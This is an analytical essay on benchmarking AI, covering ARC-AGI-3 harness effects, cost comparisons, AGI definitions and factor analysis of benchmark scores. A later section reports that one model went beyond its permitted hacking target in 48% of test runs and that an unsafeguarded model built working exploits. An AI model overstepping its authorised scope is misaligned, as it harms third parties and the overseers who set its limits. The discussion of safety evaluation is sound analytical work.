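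In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These figures come from a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and its score was much lower in a plainer one. Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to continue to distinguish people from AI even after models could finish the games.

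The RHAE score does not reflect most of Astra's lead, because an agent reaches the maximum of 1.15 on a level by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. An agent that uses half as many moves as the baseline gets the same score.

Measuring cost instead of moves reverses the result. Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting cost $17,332 for 55 hidden games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they solved.

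ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the energy a player's brain uses. A brain running at 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and nine games per session, this comes to 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize considers this closer to what we pay for when we run an AI model, but the price of a model run covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity. ARC Prize gives no figure for Astra's electricity alone. If electricity made up 1% of Astra's cost, it would come to about $3.15 per game, more than 4,000 times the figure for the brain.

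| Resource | Person | GPT-6 Astra | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves per level | Human baseline | 51.7% fewer on average | Astra |
| Money per game attempted | $12.78, plus $5 if solved | About $315 | Person |
| Electricity per game | 0.067 cents | $3.15, if 1% of the cost | Person |

The cost gap between Astra and people is smaller per solved game. If people solved 42% of games, as they did with the public ones, ARC Prize would pay them roughly $35 per solution. The figure is probably higher for the hidden games, which are harder. Astra solved nearly all the hidden games, so its cost per solution is something like nine times that of people, instead of twenty-five times. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model or raising the person.

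### Knowledge coverage

Less than a year before Astra's result, ARC Prize had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from its 2025 competition. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued that AI models reasoned well in domains that their training covered and where they could check their answers, but that their reasoning was still tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning was not.

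Part of their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's earlier puzzles, which are static pictures rather than games, use numbers to represent colours. While solving one, Gemini correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers represented. Chollet and colleagues inferred that its training data contained many ARC puzzles, and that good results therefore partly reflected familiarity with them. They placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

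The scores below 1% in March fitted this account, but Astra's do not. The designers specified in advance which knowledge the games would draw on, kept the test games hidden, and deliberately made them different from the public ones. Astra still learned them in fewer moves than people did. The 2025 finding is therefore out of date as a general limit on how efficiently AI can adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

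Astra's training may still have covered the necessary knowledge, since a developer can train a model on large numbers of similar games, and a count of moves can't distinguish a fast learner from a model with that kind of practice. ARC Prize warned of this when it launched the test. But if any success counts as proof that the training covered the task, no result could contradict that explanation. To make it testable, someone would have to say beforehand which tasks lie outside a model's knowledge, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to do.

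ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Is speed a clear metric?

Goldfeder and colleagues say a system has Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They argue that an advantage of defining intelligence by learning is that it provides "a clear metric", the speed of adapting to new tasks, whereas testing performance would require checking an ever-growing list of skills.

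Speed can be measured once someone has specified what to count, and it reveals something that a list of skills can miss. But the comparison depends on the unit, since Astra needs fewer moves than people but costs more money. Training examples, hours of computing and kilowatt-hours would also be reasonable units. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to "realistic resource constraints" without choosing among these units.

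Measuring the speed of learning also requires a target level of performance. Suppose system X learns to read X-rays with 80% accuracy from 100 examples but never gets beyond 85%. System Y needs 1,000 examples to reach 80%, and reaches 95% after 10,000. X reaches 80% ten times as fast, but only Y reaches 90%. The definition implies that the target is human performance, so we could tell which system learns faster here if we knew how accurate radiologists are. But Goldfeder and colleagues also object to anchoring tests to human performance, and tasks that humans can't do have no human level to use.

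Measuring learning speed also requires the tester to choose tasks. A system may learn to predict protein structures quickly and to fold laundry slowly, so its overall speed depends on which tasks the tester includes. Goldfeder and colleagues call testing skills one by one a Sisyphean task, but someone who measures learning speed has to pick from the same endless list. Sampling tasks can help, but it helps just as much when the tester is measuring performance. On a single task, performance is often a clearer measure than learning speed, as with the share of chess games won.

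Not everyone who values adaptation measures it by speed. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book, Kriuk (2026) counts the settings that people have to choose for a system, such as how large a step it takes when it corrects an error. Kriuk considers a system more adaptive if it needs fewer of these settings, provided it still performs competitively on a wide range of tasks. A system that learns very slowly could do well by this standard.

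Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks that are important or have utility, so as to exclude endless useless ones, but admit that they define neither word precisely. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. That may be true of their case for specialised AI, but a tester can't produce a score without making the choice. Suppose one system learns to write advertisements in a day and to diagnose a disease of poor countries in a month, and another does the reverse. The first would probably score higher than the second if tasks were weighted by market value, but lower if they were weighted by lives saved.

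## Which system is being measured

A tester who has settled the tasks, the criterion and the unit of efficiency still has to decide what is taking the test. Correspondence definitions need a line between what is inside an agent and what is outside it. For a stag, the skin will do, but the pigeon's lamp was enough to reverse a ranking in the maze example. With AI, the tester draws the line, and can draw it around any of these systems:

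- the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself
- the model with a memory, meaning whatever record of its earlier moves and thoughts it can consult
- the model with tools, such as a place to write and run programs
- the whole product, including the company's instructions, safety filters and monitoring

Nobody can really test a model's weights alone, because they only turn text into probabilities for the text that comes next. In ARC-AGI-3, other software has to describe the grid to the model, find the chosen move in its reply and press the key. ARC Prize announced at launch that its official scores would use no harness, but its setup still included a short prompt, printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, which told the model to win and added: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Someone had therefore chosen to carry the reply over. The model's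 private reasoning was not carried over, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

### What the original harness discarded

GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored only 7.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness.

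OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses that had led to them. With the first setting, retained reasoning, the model keeps this reasoning from one move to the next.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells needs at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see about 42 grids at most. Losing the early messages is a serious handicap in games whose later levels depend on lessons from earlier ones. The second setting, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary, which omits the grids but can keep a sentence about what a certain key does.

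With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% by the same formula, so Sol went from about a quarter of the average tester's score to about four-fifths. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so how much each setting contributed is unclear.

ARC Prize kept its harness bare partly because anyone can write one that contains the answers. To prove this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried these on the rest. With a harness, the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it was 0.0% with or without one. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained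 with such harnesses reflect the designers' ingenuity at least as much as the model's.

OpenAI's two settings are different, because OpenAI had not designed them for these games and already used them in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet accepted their use. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company used its own settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and costs.

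### Astra in two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both a standard harness and the provider's adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider's adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, provider's adapter (nearest $100) |
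|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The score varies by 45 points across effort settings in the standard harness, but by only about three in the adapter, partly because the adapter's scores are already close to the maximum. The small differences between the adapter's scores probably mean nothing. ARC Prize explains in its testing policy that each score comes from a single run, not an average. With 55 hidden games, one game is worth 1.8 points, so the best and third-best adapter scores differ by less than one game.

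The 96.7% with no reasoning effort is harder to explain. Astra scored 61.5 points more than it did in the standard harness at the same setting. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had almost none to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the summaries, a fuller record of the game, or a format that resembles Astra's training. ARC Prize doesn't break the gain down by cause.

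In the standard harness, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The gap equals nearly ten complete games, which seems like a lot to attribute to chance. A model with no private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. A little private reasoning might then be worse than none, because the harness discards it. Comparing the length of Astra's replies at each setting could test this guess.

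Unexpectedly, runs in the adapter also cost more when Astra reasoned less, presumably because it needed more moves and each move meant processing the history again. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy allows for a single run. A tester who enforced that limit would have stopped every run early and recorded lower scores.

### Like with like

The most widely spread comparison was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The two figures appear side by side in the results table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, where only a footnote mentions that Astra had a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison and acknowledges that TNW had repeated it. In the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

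That is still eight times as much, so TNW's headline exaggerates in the opposite direction. Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, 55 are the difference between the two models in the same harness, and 37 are the difference between the two harnesses with the same model. The two settings also don't produce a near-perfect score on their own, since Sol got only 38.3% with them on the public games.

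Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, whereas ARC Prize's official scores come from the hidden ones. The fair comparison for Sol is therefore with its 13.3% on the public games. The Decoder instead compared the 38.3% with Sol's 7.8% in the official harness and with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It isn't clear which set of games is harder. The foundation's technical report describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's scores, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

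Newer models show the same kind of gap. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that it did so with a provider's adapter and scored 70.3% in the standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Argon in both harnesses, but the adapter adds about 30 points to Astra's score and 48 to Argon's, so adding a fixed amount does not convert one kind of score into the other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%.

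### A common interface or the usual one

ARC Prize has a good case for a common interface. If each company supplies its own software, a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or better software around it. The foundation also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to work with the standard harness, which provides all the information needed to solve each game. The model just has to decide what is worth writing down, which is a real skill, and Fable 5.2's score suggests that requiring it isn't unreasonable.

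But the same interface can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays in the conversation, so a harness that deletes it may handicap them more than a model that habitually thinks in its visible replies. The bare harness also departs from the human test it is meant to match, because the human players kept their memories between key presses.

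OpenAI argues that people use its models with these settings on, and should want scores that describe what they get. This seems right to me for most readers of a benchmark. Someone who read in July that Sol scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can play would have concluded that it was very bad at learning from experience, when much of the problem was that it could not retain what had happened earlier.

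The usual settings don't stay fixed, however. OpenAI says it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, where results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. In Codex, OpenAI's programming product, Astra can now keep notes and search its earlier history instead of relying on a single summary. At launch, OpenAI planned to make this the default within weeks. Once it is the default, a score measured with compaction will describe a version of the product that fewer people use.

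ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them. A company choosing a model for its own software can use the score that matches how it will run the model. But the two scores don't give a single answer to which model is better at learning new games.

### Adding code

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. Astra built a new set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, deal with patrolling guards, and check its predictions against what happened on the board.

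Other developers have also achieved high scores with this approach. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against its observations, and uses it to plan moves. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with the same weights that had scored 13.3%. Strands Agents, which offers a toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with little more than a command line and some files. The method also helps small models. A small open model that played by writing and running Python won ARC Prize's first mid-competition award for ARC-AGI-3.

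These scores no longer come from the same conditions as the human test. The people in San Francisco couldn't run programs and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Tools also change what the count of moves measures. Once a model has a working copy of the game, it can try thousands of moves there, and only its moves in the real game count. A person has to make a move in the real game to see what happens. To make the conditions match again, ARC Prize would have to give people laptops and time to program, and the human baseline would probably fall.

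To get Schema's scores, Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80, and kept the better result. For Sol, the rerun used a higher reasoning effort. For their other score, about 99%, Opus 4.8 played first and Claude Fable 5 replayed the games that scored below 80. The system that earned 99% therefore consists of two models, a harness and a rule for choosing between attempts, while the human baseline comes from people playing each game for the first time. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the games solved, but it means the score can't show how well Opus 4.8 learns.

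### The model and the product

Companies also add software that makes a model do less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. If a tester asked both to break into a practice computer, Fable might refuse and Mythos might succeed. Fable's refusal would not show that its weights lack the skill, because Mythos has the same weights.

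Astra is a similar case within a single launch. Without its production safeguards, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI released refuses to write even a demonstration of such an attack, so customers can't rely on it to do what the tested version did.

Safeguards can change a safety score as much as memory changes a game score. One OpenAI benchmark consists of computer tasks that its staff selected to provoke misbehaviour, and a lower score is better. Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with AutoReview, an automatic check that can refuse an agent's actions. The 4.3% figure is relevant to a customer whose software includes AutoReview, while the 22.0% figure is relevant to a developer who connects Sol to software without it.

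### What a failure shows

When people ask whether a model can do something, they usually want to know whether it can do it in some reasonable setup. One success settles that question, but one failure leaves all the other setups open. In symbols, if *S*(*m*, *h*) is the score of model *m* in harness *h*, then for any particular harness *h*₀:

max over *h* of *S*(*m*, *h*) ≥ *S*(*m*, *h*₀)

Every score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve in the best harness. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, then 38.3%, then 95.35%. All three scores were valid lower bounds, but anyone who took the first as an estimate of Sol's limit greatly underestimated it.

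The formula needs to restrict which harnesses count. ARC Prize's replay harness scores 100% on the public games with any model, or none, because it replays moves that people have already found. A success shows that the whole system can do the task, and here the system includes the people who recorded the moves. To credit the model, a tester has to exclude harnesses that contain the solution, much as Chollet proposed, or put a weaker model in the same harness and check whether it still succeeds.

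Looking closely at a failure doesn't always reveal its cause. ARC Prize found recurring reasoning errors in its replays of two earlier models, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented them as the explanation for the models' low scores. OpenAI's staff saw much the same confusion when they first watched Sol, and they found that the harness caused a good part of it only by changing the harness and rerunning the games. The earlier models might not have improved as much from such a change, since a model can both forget its plans and reason badly.

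A failure is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the harness was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a skill, and that a model without the skill never passes the test. A good harness brings out the skill nine times in ten, and a poor one three times in ten. If the model fails in the good harness, the chance that it has the skill drops to about 9% (0.05/0.55). If it fails in the poor one, the chance drops only to about 41% (0.35/0.85). A pass in either harness raises it to 100%.

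### When a safety decision rests on a failure

This asymmetry does little harm when a company is choosing software. If a poor harness makes a good model look bad, the company buys another model and loses some money. The asymmetry is more dangerous when someone approves a model because it failed a test for a harmful capability.

A rule might let companies release a model without restrictions if it scores below 20% on a test of some dangerous skill. If scores on this test moved as Sol's did on the puzzle games, an examiner using the original harness would record 13.3% and approve the release. Without any change to the weights, customers could then raise the score to 38.3% by switching on two ordinary settings, and if a research group published a better harness, anyone who downloaded it could raise the score to 95%.

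A stricter limit would not have fixed this. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game before a different harness raised its score to 97.1%, so the first result would have passed under any limit. The examiner needs to estimate how well the model would do in the best system someone could build around it while it remains available. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can test again when a better harness appears, and withdraw the model if necessary. A company can't take back weights it has published, so in that case the estimate has to cover harnesses nobody has invented yet.

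A model's failure is more informative if examiners have tried hard to help it succeed. They can use the settings the developer recommends, add tools, and let several teams build their own harnesses. If they are worried about someone stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards, they should also run the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra on ExploitBench.

ARC Prize stops a model on any level where it has used five times as many moves as the typical human. This barely changes the scores in a contest of efficiency, because a solution that slow would earn at most 4% for the level. But a dangerous skill can do harm even when it is slow, just as a burglar who needs ten times as many attempts as a locksmith still gets in. A test of such a skill that used the same cut-off would record a slow success as a failure.

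In tests of whether a model misbehaves, finding no misbehavior is weaker evidence than finding some. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks, without production safeguards, to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This proves that Sol can overstep, but Astra's result is reassuring only for that setup. Zero cases in 100 attempts would make a true rate above 3% unlikely, but only for similar tasks in the same harness. A customer who gives Astra a different memory, different tools and a month to work is running a system that OpenAI's test didn't cover.

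## Replacing adaptation with a list of human abilities

Most of the trouble with harnesses, weights and baselines comes from the idea of doing well in an environment, which doesn't name any particular performance. Some researchers have therefore stopped asking how well an AI system adapts and ask whether it can do what people can do. They regard people as the one clear example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century measuring what people can do. (LeCun would object to the word "general", but a definition of human-level AI doesn't need it.)

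### Ten areas, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of this kind. It defines AGI as an AI system whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper identifies those abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Researchers developed this theory by giving people many different tests and grouping together the tests on which the same people did well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

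Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten areas from the broad abilities and give each 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people think, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 in this area, losing 2 points on induction and the single point for adaptation.

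Adaptation is still on the list, but it's worth one point in a hundred. Here it means inferring an unstated rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the examiner says only whether each card is in the right pile. Other areas also involve learning, particularly long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
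|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from October 2025, and both models are now far behind the best ones. The scores still show how the method works.

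The definition has an advantage over a list that a company draws up for its own model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition's structure comes from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop the areas in which a system does badly. But the paper distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, weight them and certify the result. CHC theory doesn't require vision and mathematics to have equal weight, for example.

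### How far the total moves

Suppose an evaluator cares most about schoolwork and gives 20% of the weight each to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, with the remaining 40% split equally among the other seven areas. GPT-5 got 90%, 100% and 100% of the available points in the first three areas and averaged 40% in the rest, so its total is 0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) + 0.4 × 40 = 74%. If the evaluator instead gives 20% to each of the three memory areas and splits the remaining 40% equally among the others, GPT-5's total is 44%.

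The choice of areas also matters. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities compiled by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the senses or body. They also count memory storage and retrieval separately, which gives memory more weight than in McGrew's list, where the two are a single ability.

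| How the areas count | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal areas, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics at 20% each | 41% | 74% |
| The three memory areas at 20% each | 24% | 44% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged, nine equal areas | 28% | 61% |
| Six physical or sensory abilities added with scores of zero, sixteen equal areas | 17% | 36% |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in every row. No choice of weights for the ten published areas could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in all of them, like agent C in the earlier example with three games. The weights also have no effect on what counts as full AGI, because a weighted average can reach 100% only if the system gets full marks in every area that has any weight. They do affect how far a system appears to be from full AGI, and so how fast the field seems to be moving.

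Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything new. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and objects to adding up the areas at all, because strength in one then makes up for failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

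Score = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in the *n* areas, and *p* controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average, which Fourati puts at 58% for GPT-5, a point higher than the published total. As *p* falls, the weakest areas matter more. GPT-5's score drops to 50% when *p* is 0.5 and to 0% when *p* is −1. Averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives 24%.

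Between these cases, when *p* is 0, the average is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 should get zero, because its score for memory is zero. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces the zero with one millionth to avoid an error. Replacing it with 1% instead would give about 39%. To justify the smaller number, an evaluator would need a reason to think that GPT-5's memory is a millionth as good as a person's rather than a hundredth, and no test of memory is that precise.

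Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. The resemblance is weak evidence, since a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different percentage. The objection to letting strong abilities compensate for weak ones is more convincing than the 24% figure. A person who forgets every conversation overnight needs help to live, even if they are good at calculus. But an AI that forgets may still do a great deal of work, so how much a gap matters depends on what the system is for.

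### Which people?

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested. Many well-educated adults would fall short, because the list of abilities includes calculus, keeping a musical beat and English punctuation. A blind professor would lose all the points for visual processing, although few people would say that the professor lacked general intelligence.

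AI can be compared with the range of real people instead of an imaginary ideal person. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach and proposes ranking systems by both performance and generality. Shane Legg co-wrote the paper, sixteen years after he and Hutter had tried to define intelligence without reference to people. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

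The percentile depends heavily on who counts as skilled. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 adults can read Portuguese, and a program translates a Portuguese letter better than the 950 who can't and 10 of the 50 who can. It beats 96% of all the adults, which would be enough for Expert, but only 20% of those who can read Portuguese, so it is rated Emerging.

A general system also has to reach its level on most tasks, which brings back the problem of choosing and counting tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the scheme rated the systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

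Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes both the tasks and the people more fully. The paper, which Legg again co-wrote, lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs such as speech, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

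In their procedure, testers give the system a broad set of unpublished tasks, give the same tasks to people under the same conditions, and then plot where the system falls in the human range for each faculty. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

Burnell and colleagues keep the ten results separate, so they don't have to decide how to weight faculties such as attention and social cognition against each other. They still have to combine several tasks into one score for each faculty. The profiles they publish are hypothetical, because good tests don't yet exist for much of the list. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create new tests.

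One of their example profiles describes a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. Few people would manage this. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, one in eleven would be. A system can therefore fail this test and still have a better overall profile than most of the people sampled.

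The two lists of ten also differ considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the total to speed, while Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Only Burnell and colleagues list attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. Both teams drew on research into human cognition, so these differences suggest that the research doesn't determine a single list for testing machines.

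### Work that people get paid for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at work rather than by a list of faculties, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this in *The Myth of AGI* as one of several definitions that suit the people using them. One advantage of the definition is that many people care directly about whether a system can do such work, whether or not its abilities resemble ours. The definition also includes physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude.

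The definition doesn't specify whether "most" work means most hours or most pay. Suppose an economy consists of 60 hours of caring and building at £12 an hour, and 40 hours of software and legal work at £40 an hour. A system that outperforms people only at software and law covers 40% of the hours but 69% of the pay, so it is AGI only if we measure work by pay. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system has to outperform average workers or the best in each trade. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as impossible to assess, which is consistent with their general objection to testing skills one by one.

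Hanna and Bender also describe a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft used a much more exact criterion, whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

### Do AI systems have the same abilities?

All the lists of faculties come from research on people. When a psychologist tests someone's memory with a short story, the result also gives some indication of how well that person will remember a meeting. The same inference works for an AI system only if its abilities are structured like a person's.

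Factor analysis is the usual way to investigate that structure. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some test scores rise and fall together. In the simplest version, each score is the sum of a general factor and a remainder that belongs to that test alone:

Score on test *j* = *λ*ⱼ × *g* + remainder

Here *g* is the general factor, and the loading *λ*ⱼ measures how strongly test *j* depends on it. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. In people, the largest component typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

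In language models it is usually larger. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the biggest recent study of leading models, starts with 421 configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, so the main results rest on those. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used 156 models and ten benchmarks, found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the total variation. Krakauer reports that an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%.

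These percentages don't show that AI models have more general intelligence than people do, because a general factor describes differences within a group and so depends on who is in the group. Suppose one new model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in writing, and another scores 60 and 80. The correlation between the two subjects is −1, since the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. If we add an old model that scores 10 in both, the correlation rises to 0.85, although neither new model has changed.

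Real samples contain many such old models. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample is too small to be sure that the drop is real. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of open models was largely a proxy for their size. Larger and newer models often are better at many things, so the factor is real, but it may reflect general progress in building models more than any single ability inside them.

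Krakauer's results illustrate how much the factor can change. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, the largest component accounted for 92% of the differences in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models from late 2024 onwards, it accounted for 64%, as models that specialise in reasoning outscored the others on some tasks. The second group is small, so the drop may be partly chance. But if a dominant factor indicated general intelligence, these results would imply that the earlier, weaker models were more generally intelligent than the later ones.

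Researchers also disagree about the factors beneath the general factor. Zhu notes that one study found three factors in 29 models, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60, and that the number depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, but it couldn't explain all the relationships between questions.

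Finding a separate factor for each benchmark doesn't show that AI systems have the human structure of abilities, because the people who wrote the benchmarks decided which questions belonged together. The studies also leave most of CHC theory untested. Zhu's benchmarks mainly cover academic knowledge, coding, following instructions, long documents and paid work, and the only one with images had too few scores for the main analysis. The studies therefore can't show whether hearing, memory and reaction time are related in AI systems as they are in people.

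### When the same question measures something else

Even if people and models had the same factors, their scores might not be comparable. Comparing them requires measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in both groups. In symbols, if *X* is the score on a question and *ξ* is the ability it should measure:

P(*X* | *ξ*, person) = P(*X* | *ξ*, AI system)

A person and an AI system with equal ability should have the same chance of each possible score on a test. A word problem about cricket fails this condition when given to people who are equally good at arithmetic but don't all know the rules. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this condition, known as invariance, necessary for valid comparisons between populations. Researchers can check for it by fitting the same factor model to both groups and comparing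 the loadings and other parameters.

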